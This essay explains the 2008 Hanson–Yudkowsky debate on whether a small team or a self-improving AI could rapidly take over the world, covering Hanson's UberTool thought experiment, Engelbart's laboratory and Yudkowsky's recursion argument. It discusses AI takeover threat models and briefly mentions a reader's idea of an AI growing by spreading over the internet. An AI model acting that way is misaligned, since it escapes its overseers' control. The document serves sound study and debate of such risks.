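# Robin Hanson's UberTool Thought Experiment and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Reply

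## The company Hanson asked investors to consider

On 12 November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The company plans to improve its own tools in private, and to use the better tools to improve them further, until it can enter and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them to invest in it. Yudkowsky expected something similar of artificial intelligence, and Hanson's question started an argument between the two that filled the blog for the next month.

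According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the blog began in November 2006 as a group project on how people can correct for their own biases. It had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts until Yudkowsky left for a sister blog, Less Wrong, in early 2009. Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He has degrees in physics and philosophy and, according to the university's *Robin D. Hanson* page, spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making advanced AI safe and later published the exchange as a book.

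In that book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, start from a good deal of common ground. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few events in history would compare with it. They parted over one scenario, in which a single AI that programmers have written by hand goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance of that below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. (Hanson thought that software copies of human brains would probably come first.)

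The debaters used "foom" to mean a very fast rise in an AI's abilities, driven by the AI improving itself. Yudkowsky had in mind weeks or hours, though he later allowed that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. While most critics, according to Yudkowsky, objected to the speed, Hanson objected to the idea that a foom would happen in one place. He doubted a local takeoff, in which one project grows rapidly and pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and expected any great speed-up to spread across the whole economy. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the view he rejects, in which one AI system and a small team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find a big innovation in the AI's software architecture.

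Hanson and Yudkowsky held a live debate in June 2011 on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reports that Yudkowsky led the audience vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards, but he concluded little from the result.

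UberTool is a local takeoff scenario without AI. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), published three days after he introduced the company, Hanson asked why anyone who finds UberTool's plan unreasonable should worry that a small team of AI minds will improve itself and take over.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson starts from the ordinary fact that some companies make tools, some redesign them, and all of them use tools to do so. He says that tools of type A "aid" tools of type B if people use A when they improve B. Some of these relations form a loop, called an aiding cycle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A.

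In a machine shop, lathes and micrometers form a small loop in which each tool helps improve the other. A micrometer measures tiny distances by the turning of a fine screw, which the shop cuts on a lathe. A more accurate lathe cuts a more even screw, which makes a better micrometer. The machinists then use that micrometer to check the parts of their next lathe.

Hanson claims that tools improve together especially quickly when the cycle is short and the aid is strong. Suppose, using invented figures, that one trip round the machine shop's loop takes six months and removes 20% of the lathe's error. After three years and six trips, 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the original error would remain. If the loop ran through more kinds of tool and took a year, the shop would complete only three trips in that time, and 51% would remain. If the loop still took six months but each trip removed just 2%, 89% would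 remain.

Hanson calls such a period of joint improvement a "storm" and thinks storms usually end soon. In the machine shop, the storm ends when the remaining error is smaller than the amount the metal expands on a warm afternoon. A finer micrometer then barely improves the next lathe, and the machinists must wait for someone to solve a different problem.

Hanson counts no more than three storms in human history with effects large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. The post does not list them, but the transitions he cites elsewhere in the debate are the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. Earlier in 2008 he had argued that each of these sped up the accumulation of further innovations by a factor of sixty or more. He had also argued that the first farmers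 and the first industrialists were mainly better at improving than the people before them, and not much more productive.

In Hanson's thought experiment, a venture capitalist reviews a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has identified a set of tools that can be used to improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on improving them rapidly together. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue this closed process until it can suddenly "take over the world", by which Hanson means that its costs would be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries.

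Secrecy matters to the plan because if UberTool sold each new tool as soon as it was ready, competitors would use it to improve their own, and the gains would spread through the economy as usual. By keeping its tools to itself, UberTool could turn rapid improvement into a takeover, but it would have almost no revenue and no customers until the end.

Hanson grants that gains on this scale might tempt an investor even if the chance of success were very small. But he asks what it would take to convince anyone that the chance is even that large.

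### What the readers answered

One commenter replied as if he were a professional investor and rejected the deal both as an early backer and as a later one. As an early backer, he would want a working prototype, outside experts to vouch for it, and founders who had put at least a fifth of their net worth into the firm. As a later one, he would also want an advanced prototype, a named industry to enter first, revenue and profit forecasts, and an exit date. UberTool offers a few patents and a promise to become the cheapest producer at some unspecified time. He wrote that he would not even screen the deal without an advanced prototype.

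Others asked why UberTool needed their money. One compared the proposal to television advertisements that promise a fortune for working at home, arguing that if the opportunity is so good, the people selling it should be taking it themselves. The objection isn't decisive, since a team can have a good idea and no cash. But it is stronger against a firm whose tools are supposed to make it fantastically productive, because that productivity should produce some income early on.

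A third worry was that an investor's shares might be worthless if UberTool succeeded, the very outcome that made the gamble attractive. One reader pointed out that once UberTool had more power than every government, nobody could enforce a shareholder's rights against it. The investor would need some guarantee that the firm would treat people well afterwards, or at least treat the investor well.

The strongest objection to the plan as Hanson wrote it came from a reader who denied that improvement storms work in private. The reader argued that in every case so far, including the big ones, improvement had depended on the outside world for feedback as well as funds: "There's no such thing as progress in a vacuum." A sensible investor would therefore ask for a road map of intermediate stages, each useful to somebody. In the machine shop, machinists learn of errors their micrometers missed when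 customers send back parts that do not fit, but UberTool has no customers to give it this kind of feedback.

Years later, a reader argued in a Less Wrong thread, *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, that the firm's small size is a further handicap. A firm can put its profits into growing or into becoming more productive. Finding a better method costs about the same whatever the firm's size, but a large firm can apply the method to more work. UberTool spends nearly everything on productivity while it is too small to gain much from each discovery. The reader thought an AI might avoid the problem by also growing, for instance by spreading over the internet.

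Another commenter accepted that world-changing sets of tools probably exist and asked how UberTool had found one. If there are trillions of possible development paths and millions would work, there must still be billions of failures that somebody could make sound wonderful. A persuasive account of the firm's chosen set would therefore be weak evidence, and the firm would have to show a method for telling good sets from bad ones.

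Yudkowsky's answer, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint beneath the post, bases the standard on the size of the invention. UberTool would have to be doing something "the same order of Cool" as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, although he thinks farming is too low a standard. If an investor concludes, without exaggeration, that the project is a much larger innovation than farming, Yudkowsky asks, why should it not have at least as large an effect? He concedes that venture capitalists have the habit of exaggerating and a motive to do so.

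That judgement is hard to make beforehand. If Hanson is right that the first farmers were hardly more productive than their neighbours, an investor among them would have seen nothing very cool. To apply Yudkowsky's test, an investor has to recognise a change in the rate of improvement before it has produced much improvement.

Yudkowsky added that he would be highly sceptical of UberTool founders who talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would not act that way. His suspicion fits the worry about worthless shares, because a team that expects to remake the economy has little reason to value its future as though markets will carry on as before. But the professional investor rejects the founders for lacking the kind of financial plan that would make Yudkowsky distrust them.

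### A small chance of billions

Hanson returned to the subject of investors in his 4 December post "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". A hockey-stick plan forecasts sales that stay flat for a while and then shoot upwards. Internet start-ups were notorious for such forecasts during the dot-com boom. Hanson was responding to Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would "flatline or FOOM". Yudkowsky reasoned that only a narrow range of possible speeds would seem gradual to people, so an AI would probably improve either too slowly to matter or too fast to follow.

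Hanson imagines a company that argues for its forecast in the same style. It has examined many models of demand for its product, and nearly all of them fall into two classes. Investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow class and soon make billions in the fast class. The company concludes that the venture is a great investment even if the fast class has only a 0.1% chance of being right.

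Hanson gives no exact payoff. Take a profit of $2 billion as an illustration, and assume that the investor otherwise loses the whole $1 million:

- Expected profit from success: 0.001 × $2,000,000,000 = $2,000,000
- Expected loss from failure: 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000
- Expected gain overall: $1,001,000

On these figures, the investor loses the stake 999 times in 1,000 but roughly doubles it on average. The bet breaks even if the chance of success is one in 2,001.

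Hanson accepts the multiplication but objects to where the 0.1% comes from. The company counted models, and because about half the models on its list explode, 0.1% looks very cautious. But the list contains only models that somebody was able to write down, and an investor can't infer from the share that explode how often real ventures do. Hanson looks at the record instead. Very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Few nations or species grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long, and the silence of the universe suggests to him that explosive growth is rare there too. He adds that new ventures usually have a coherent story to justify their forecasts.

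The decision depends on the 0.1% chance of success. If the chance were one in a million, again purely as an illustration, the expected profit from success would fall to $2,000, against an almost certain loss of $1 million. The calculation is a poor guide here because a company that cannot show its chance is 0.1% can always make the investment look worthwhile by promising a bigger prize. Hanson's examples are a reason to distrust the 0.1%, but he offers no better figure and no count of ventures from which to estimate one.

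Yudkowsky replied that some predictions of hockey-stick growth come true. He agreed that most AIs would not take off and that a good AI design seemed harder to create than Microsoft's business plan. But he argued that because Microsoft and Google exist, no universal law of diminishing returns can rule out that kind of growth, however many dot-com companies made foolish claims. Hanson answered that he had never said that nothing explodes, only that being able to find models with an explosion in them "says little about if it will actually happen".

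Hanson has the stronger argument about investment. Microsoft and Google show that the chance of success is above zero, but an investor also needs to know how many ventures with equally good stories failed. The two companies also aren't close precedents for UberTool, since both released products to outside users long before they were dominant.

Yudkowsky's argument about why growth slows is harder to dismiss. He said human economies slow down for reasons such as bad incentives, regulation, and the difficulty of running large organisations, and he saw no reason why a single mind should suffer from them. If he is right, the record of companies may be the wrong evidence to use. Hanson replied that growth slows for a more basic reason, which is that people take the easiest gains first, and he saw no obvious reason why an AI would not do the same.

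Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether an AI's growth would be a new kind of growth. Yudkowsky called a process recursive when its final output feeds back into the design of whatever is doing the improving, as when minds begin to make minds. Hanson thought economies were already full of such loops. For example, cheaper transport lets people trade over a wider area, which supports more specialised firms, and some of those firms build better transport.

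One reply under "Fund UberTool?" proposed that historical cases are the strongest way to show a small chance of something big. Hanson offered such a case the next day, using Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory as his example.

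## Hanson's test case: Douglas Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart was an electrical engineer, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In a post of 13 November 2008, Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out an UberTool plan. The mouse was a by-product of Engelbart's plan, which he worked on at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, and set out in a report to the US Air Force in October 1962.

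### What Engelbart proposed

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, asked how people could get better at understanding and solving complex problems. He doubted that raw intelligence was usually what held them back. People already solve problems far beyond their unaided powers, because their culture gives them what he called augmentation means. He sorted these into four classes:

- artifacts, the physical objects people use to handle things and symbols
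- language, the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them
- methodology, the procedures and strategies a person follows when working on a problem
- training, the practice people need before they can use the other three well

Engelbart wanted to improve all four as one system. He imagined an architect designing a house at a screen about three feet across. The architect's computer works out that one window will throw a strong reflection onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. For this help, the architect must keep his specifications in linked lists that the computer can search, so he needs a new method and training as well as a new machine. Engelbart expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others. He thought the eventual gains might compare with those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

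Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They can do much of their work alone, and it is fairly easy to check whether a program runs. The research would also need a great deal of programming, so a team that made programmers better would also improve itself. In his words, the researchers "are developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong."

The plan called for a group of four to six people whose whole job was to become more effective at that job. They would build rough tools quickly, then use them on the harder problems. Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but he now thought that success would need no elaborate measurement, because anyone could see the team writing programs faster or finding the faults in old ones sooner. If no gains were obvious "after a year or so", the team should become more scientific.

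Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2002) compares it to starting a computer, where a small piece of permanent code fetches instructions that fetch more, until the whole machine is running. Engelbart also divided an organisation's work into three levels. In the machine shop, level A is cutting parts for customers, and level B is making a better micrometer. Level C is improving how the machinists find such improvements, and Engelbart thought the benefits of money spent there would multiply through the other two levels.

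Unlike UberTool's plan, bootstrapping shares its results with outsiders. In Engelbart's 1962 report, one group makes tools for the researchers and another turns those tools into systems for outsiders, so that the products are "siphoned to the world". By 2002 he was arguing that even competitors should share their work at level C.

### The laboratory and the 1968 demonstration

Barnes (1997) describes the laboratory's funding in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*. The Air Force and SRI paid for the 1962 report. In early 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) approved funds, and NASA added more through a manager named Bob Taylor. Taylor later moved to ARPA and, according to the Computer History Museum, continued to fund Engelbart from there. The laboratory's first computer cost over $100,000 and read its programs from paper tape, which the staff had to reload after a crash.

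Engelbart's group, the Augmentation Research Center, built a program called NLS, short for "oNLine System". Staff used it to write, edit and link documents on screens, and to comment on each other's work. They tried pointing devices for the knee and the head, but these cramped the muscles. They also found that the mouse worked better than the light pen or the joystick. A practised user held the mouse in one hand and typed commands with the other on a five-key keyset.

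On 9 December 1968, Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He had a staff of 16 and had spent most of his grant on the event, including on a video projector and microwave links to the laboratory 30 miles away. On a 20-foot screen he collapsed a document to its headings, followed links between files, and talked by video with a colleague in Menlo Park while both looked at the same text. The audience was enthralled, though commercial computer makers thought the system impractical.

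*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) gives the best account of what followed. By 1969 the team had grown to about 30. That year the laboratory became the second site on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Engelbart had volunteered to run the network's information centre. He hoped that the network's users would take up NLS and become the next stage of his bootstrapping, but most wanted a reference library. Several people who had built NLS left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In 1972 Engelbart put the remaining staff into compulsory weekly discussion groups, which exposed quarrels over his leadership but did not settle them.

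Hanson says that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Bardini and Friedewald write that sponsors withdrew gradually, that ARPA stopped its funding in 1974, and that SRI sold the project to a company called Tymshare in 1977. Barnes dates the transfer to 1978, but Engelbart worked at Tymshare from January 1977, according to a biographical note to his talk *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. The staff had shrunk from about 35 to a dozen, and finally to Engelbart alone.

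### Hanson's argument

Hanson made his case in "Engelbart as UberTool?", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, and in *Friendly Teams* two days later. He did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computers were the most powerful invention of his century, and he foresaw in detail what tools they would make possible.
2. Computer tools improve one another in unusually tight loops.
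3. Engelbart led a skilled team for many years on a plan to use tools to make better tools, and the team built working systems far ahead of their time.
4. If a head start on a powerful new technology lets a small team take over, this team should have had a decent chance.
5. The team displaced almost nothing, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools.
6. Favourable conditions of this kind are therefore a poor reason to expect a small team to take over.

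The fourth step draws on the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In each case, Hanson says, a small part of the old world had a head start on a faster way of growing and displaced most of the rest. He asks whether Engelbart's group might have done the same to the industrial economy, and whether everyone else should then have worried about how friendly the group was.

Hanson attributes the failure to the number of small discoveries that a useful tool needs. Engelbart had the big ideas, but Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference. A demonstration shows what a tool does but not the "thousands of small insights" that make it effective. Those insights usually build up among a large community of people who make and use such tools.

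The laboratory's history supports him, although he doesn't discuss it. NLS had electronic mail by the early 1970s, but people on the ARPANET used simpler mail programs and the NLS version never spread beyond the laboratory. In October 1973 Richard Watson, a senior member of staff, wrote that NLS was not finished in enough detail for much of the information centre's work, and that the staff had sometimes misjudged what the network's users needed because they thought in terms of NLS. A team that tests its tools mainly on itself learns what suits that team. When PARC redesigned Engelbart's system for other people, it kept the mouse but paired it with an ordinary keyboard. According to Bardini and Friedewald, this combination made no sense to Engelbart.

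Engelbart would have disputed that lesson. In his 2002 talk he complained that designers cared too much about ease of use, as if everyone should ride a tricycle because a bicycle takes practice. In his view, a large community of users can also lead designers to shape a tool around what beginners like.

Hanson ends by challenging anyone who finds UberTool's plan unreasonable to give some other reason to expect a small team of AI minds to take over.

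### How much one laboratory can show

Engelbart was not really running an UberTool. Hanson says that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world. The government funded the team, which showed its best work to a thousand rivals and meant to give its tools away. One reader of Hanson's first post added that a lack of foresight seldom limits a company, which also needs marketing, timing and good management, and thought that Engelbart's group was weak in business sense. A secretive and well-funded firm that wanted to dominate industries might have done better.

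Engelbart's laboratory is also only one case. Suppose an optimist gives a team like Engelbart's a 10% chance of taking over and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. The optimist expects failure 90% of the time and the sceptic 99.9%, so a single failure favours the sceptic by only 1.11 to 1. It would take about 20 independent failures to favour the sceptic by eight to one. Readers suggested other organisations that might have taken over, including IBM, AT&T and the electricity companies of Edison's day, but none was a small team working on its own tools.

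Hanson's observation about the team's productivity is much better evidence. Publicity and poor business sense can explain why a laboratory fails to conquer an industry, but they don't explain why its own programmers fail to speed up. Someone who expects tools to compound should also expect to see some acceleration long before a takeover. Nor did the money run out too early for this to show. ARPA paid for about eleven years, and Engelbart had hoped for obvious gains after one. (The team got its first time-sharing computer only in 1968, so six years may be a fairer count.)

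Hanson gives no evidence for the observation, and says only that the tools "did not seem" to have had this effect. He has some support from Donald Wallace, a member of the laboratory, who wrote in an internal memo in November 1973 that there had been some progress, but that most people agreed a breakthrough in programming was still necessary and perhaps long overdue. Eleven years earlier, Engelbart had chosen programmers as the first people to augment. The memo is odd, since Wallace argues in it that Engelbart was keeping his staff confused on purpose to provoke a breakthrough, but he mentions the lack of one as something his colleagues already accepted.

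Other staff had complained in 1972 that the laboratory put up makeshift systems in a hurry and never went back to redesign them. Engelbart had asked for rough scaffolding in his 1962 report, and some of it seems to have become permanent. His plan also did not account for the time that bootstrapping would require staff to spend learning. Barnes reports that the system changed every six to eight months, and that the staff had to keep learning new roles and ways of working. In an invented example, a new version that lasts six months and saves everyone 5% of their time would save each person 1.3 weeks of work. If it took two weeks to learn, the team would lose time overall.

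On the other side, the Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, attributes the laboratory's unusually creative record largely to everybody there working in the new way. Engelbart said in 2002 that hyperlinks had been critical in helping his teams keep track of their work. The laboratory's 17 people had also built a remarkable amount by 1968. But the tools may not be the reason, since Wallace later called his colleagues the best people in the industry at the time.

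The departures for PARC provide a crude test of whether the laboratory's people or its tools mattered more. NLS stayed at SRI when its builders left. The laboratory's technical contribution to the ARPANET then slowed markedly in 1972, while PARC went on to lead the development of personal computing. This is roughly what we would expect if the people mattered more than the software. But the test is far from clean. Bardini and Friedewald think the discussion groups of 1972 may also have slowed the laboratory's work, and PARC had Xerox's money.

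A measurement of the gain would be stronger evidence than this testimony, but Bardini and Friedewald report none. In the 1962 report, a character says that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it, but this is part of an imaginary demonstration that Engelbart wrote to convey what the future might be like. A real figure is hard to reconstruct because Engelbart chose to rely on gains that anyone could see. The testimony still makes a runaway improvement very unlikely, since people inside the laboratory would have noticed one, but a modest gain is possible.

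### Did UberTool succeed after all?

Under a later post by Yudkowsky, a reader objected that Engelbart's project had more or less worked. The reader called computers, the internet and Google together the ultimate UberTool, and said engineers could not lay out the two billion transistors of the next processor without the current one. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Engelbart's failure that computer tools do little to improve each other. But it helps Hanson more than Yudkowsky, because the improvement ran through thousands of firms and millions of users and no single team kept the gains, which is how Hanson expects rapid growth to happen. Yudkowsky answered that humanity might well be in a foom compared with the rest of the biosphere, but that his question was whether one AI could go foom compared with human society.

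Yudkowsky had already asked Hanson a different question under "Friendly Teams", which was what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier successful takeovers of the world. He said he meant the beginning of life, which he soon wrote about in "The First World Takeover", and the arrival of human brains, not farming or industry.

Hanson referred him to an earlier post on what makes such transitions unequal, and the next day published a list of factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when rivals can copy one another or need one another's supplies. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, while farming and industry had much less unequal results. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

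On this account, Engelbart's laboratory failed to pull ahead partly because it was open. Its ideas leaked through a public demonstration and through staff who left for PARC. The thousands of small insights also fit this account, because a tool that depends on many small choices gives no one a decisive lead. But this explanation applies to AI only if AI projects leak too. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values would be to cooperate.

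Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term.

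## Yudkowsky's reply: Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up toolmaking

Yudkowsky spent much of the next three weeks trying to explain the term. In response to Hanson's test case, he argued that Engelbart's tools helped people with many tasks, but too little with inventing the next tools. He expressed this using a quantity from nuclear physics.

### A reactor and a compiler

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, but if k is above 1, the reaction grows.

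Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place, his team drew out the last control rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, until the final step, when it kept rising. At that point k was 1.0006 and the radiation was doubling every two minutes. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold rise. At k = 0.9994, a single neutron would have started a chain of about 1,700 (1 ÷ 0.0006) before the reaction died out. A process that has always died out may therefore be only slightly short of one that keeps growing.

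Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a reactor repeats the same event, while nobody can make the same improvement to a tool twice. So progress in tools will never be as smooth or as easy to calculate as a reactor's chain reaction. For tools, k is at best a rough average over many different improvements.

His example of a low k is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, it normally speeds up only once, because the fast version makes the same changes as the slow one. But if the compiler usually runs out of time before it has tried every possible change, a faster version would try more of them.

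Say the first round makes the compiler 20% faster. It now gets 20% more done in the same time, so the second round yields 1.2 × 20% = 24%. The third yields 1.24 × 20% = 24.8%, the fourth 24.96%, and the total never passes 25%. (Yudkowsky admits that it is unrealistic to assume that more searching brings proportionally more speed.) The successive additions are 20, 4, 0.8 and 0.16 percentage points. Each is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the additions form a geometric series:

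20 + 20(0.2) + 20(0.2)² + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 25

With the same first gain, the total would be 40% for a k of 0.5, 200% for a k of 0.9, and unlimited for a k of 1. So a tool can be very useful and still have a low k if it improves something other than toolmaking.

A program also doesn't get a high k just by being able to rewrite itself. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, which worked by rules of thumb and could change them, including its rules for changing rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without ever having played a human. But its changes to itself led to too few further changes, and it stalled even though Lenat stepped in to help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which Hanson found quite plausible.

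### Why Engelbart's k was low

Yudkowsky first applied k to Engelbart on 25 November, in a post called ". . . Recursion, Magic", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He wrote that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some about computers, but that people still do most of the work and a mouse does not design a better mouse. He added that things might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

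The next day Yudkowsky gave the full argument in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". His first reaction to Hanson's example had been "What on Earth? With a mouse?", but the comparison seemed more reasonable to him after he read the opening of Engelbart's 1962 report, since something that makes its users smarter at least sounds like an UberTool. He thought Engelbart had made two mistakes.

One mistake was to underestimate how much thinking is unconscious. People notice the words they type, but they can't observe the brain processes that produce a good sentence or argument. Yudkowsky supposes that Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from using a typewriter. An expected gain of 20% would then be about 2%.

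If a page takes 120 minutes to write and 20 of those go to retyping and correction, a word processor that eliminates both cuts the time to 100 minutes, and the writer produces 20% more pages. If retyping and correction take only 2 minutes, the time falls to 118 minutes and output rises by 1.7%. The same applies to a toolmaker inventing the next tool, which is where Yudkowsky thought nearly all the hard work was hidden.

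Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart was also wrong to imagine that everyone would use computers as Engelbart did. Yudkowsky's example is the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it over more than a year, and they produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. Good designers are rare, and no software had yet turned an average user into one.

Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. His first charge is also a little unfair to Engelbart, who wanted to change people's language, methods and training along with their machines. Yudkowsky himself counted new methods of thinking, such as science, among the most powerful improvements in history.

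The rest of his argument compares the team with the world outside the laboratory. Suppose a team becomes 50% more productive, this leads to a further 10% gain, and that gain leads to a further 1%. The team is then 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 = 1.67 times as productive as it was. If the outside world has a thousand times as many brains, the team would still have to become about 600 times more productive to match it. If each gain had been 50%, 18 of them would have been enough.

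A small firm also gets most of its progress from other people. Engelbart's laboratory bought its computers and electricity, and could not use its own tools to improve either. Yudkowsky imagines a firm that creates 1% of the progress it uses. If its staff become 50% more productive, the firm's total progress rises by only 0.5%. To double its rate of progress by its own efforts, it would have to make its staff 101 times as productive. Yudkowsky compares this to a reactor in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He adds that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential, so nobody would notice a 0.5% improvement.

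This last argument is the strongest of the four. A few days later Yudkowsky wrote that human knowledge has built on itself with k above 1, even though human brains have stayed roughly the same. If so, hidden mental work can't be what keeps k below 1, since all of civilisation has the same limitation. Engelbart's laboratory differed from civilisation mainly in producing so little of the progress it depended on. But that is close to Hanson's explanation, that useful tools need many small insights from a large community.

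### What Yudkowsky concedes, and the exception

Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that Engelbart would not have gotten far ahead of everyone else by keeping his tools private and trying to run an UberTool, even if he had made his own chips and generated his own power. Yudkowsky adds that computer mice did spread around the world, but slowly and as part of ordinary economic growth.

He also doubts UberTools in general, because a lasting advantage can be widely known and still leave most of the economy untouched. The investor Warren Buffett had earned higher returns than the economy at large for decades, and many people expected him to continue. Yet investors did not put in enough money to eliminate his advantage, and his company grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits.

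Yudkowsky argues that a tool that is itself a mind would be an exception. Such a tool could take over the hidden thinking that a better keyboard doesn't help with, and a growing share of the work that a firm otherwise gets from outside. In the example above, if the firm produced 50% of the progress it uses instead of 1%, a 50% gain in productivity would speed up its progress by 25% instead of 0.5%. If the firm produced all of the progress it uses, its progress would speed up by the full 50%, and it could apply all of that gain to the next round.

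This is a good reason to think that Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a mind that can do everybody's work, but it does not show that a small team could build one. An early AI that did a tenth of the developers' work would leave the team dependent on the rest of the world for nearly everything else, much as Engelbart was.

One commenter asked why taking over industries should require self-improvement at all, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s to build a new kind of computer for AI. The project relied little on self-improvement and did not need human-level AI, but people at the time seriously discussed its political consequences. The commenter is right that a firm with one sufficiently large advantage would not need its gains to compound. Hanson's UberTool needs them to compound because it starts so small. A national programme starts with far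 more, so it is a poor guide to what a small team can do. The Japanese project also didn't take over the computer industry, so it is weak evidence that taking over industries without self-improvement is any easier.

### The dispute over "recursive"

Hanson responded to the post of 25 November by asking whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950s tools, even at making better computer tools. He also asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to a mind's own design "recursive", when so many other innovations had opened up new ways to grow.

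Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the 10% as a generous estimate of how much a computer raises its user's intelligence. He cared about the part of that improvement that people could reinvest in better tools, and he did not think gains in office work counted. He then asked whether computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, given that some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor. But Hanson had asked about computers rather than the mouse, and 10% is very hard to believe as an estimate for programming.

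Hanson's question discredits the estimate, but Yudkowsky's argument about the small firm largely holds without it. Suppose that modern tools make a firm's staff ten times as productive. If the firm creates 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, its total rises from 100 units to 109, so it moves only 9% faster.

Yudkowsky (2008) offered the definition his other question needed in *Sustained Strong Recursion* on 5 December. He began with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. If the man buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest too, his past earnings have raised his income, but only once. If he instead owned $100,000 of bonds paying 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding would grow by 4% a year and reach about $324,000 after thirty years.

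Yudkowsky writes the change as replacing y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y). In the first equation, the amount y depends only on the elapsed time t, while in the second, the speed at which y grows depends on the current amount of y. If F is a straight line, F(t) = A × t, the second equation becomes dy/dt = A × y, and its solution grows exponentially.

He also proposed testing the system by giving it a windfall and seeing whether it then grows faster. He applied this test to Intel, the chip maker, and guessed that its engineers might take 19 months to double computing power if they had only computers from 1998, instead of the usual 18, and 17 months if they had computers from 2018. At the usual pace, computers become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, so on his guess a hundredfold better tool would make the engineers only 6% faster.

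For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, and that the factories and the rest of the economy kept pace. After chip speed first doubled, in 18 months, the engineers would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after 4.5. The times add up to 36 months, by which point chip speed would have doubled infinitely many times. He called this unrealistic and said that physical limits would stop it. He used it to show how much engineers who run on computers differ from those who only use them.

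In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a reader who had worked at Intel told Yudkowsky that the first half of the comparison was wrong. The reader estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make the chip design cycle hundreds of times faster, because designers depend on simulations. He assumed they would not speed up development of the manufacturing process, which requires physical experiments and limits how many transistors fit on a chip. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics.

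The correction leaves room for Yudkowsky's guess about the overall pace, since a bottleneck in manufacturing could hold up even very fast designers. But it suggests that ordinary companies already had stronger feedback between tools than he had supposed. That favours Hanson, who thought such loops were common and rarely led to a takeover. (Intel sold its chips to everyone, so it was not an UberTool.)

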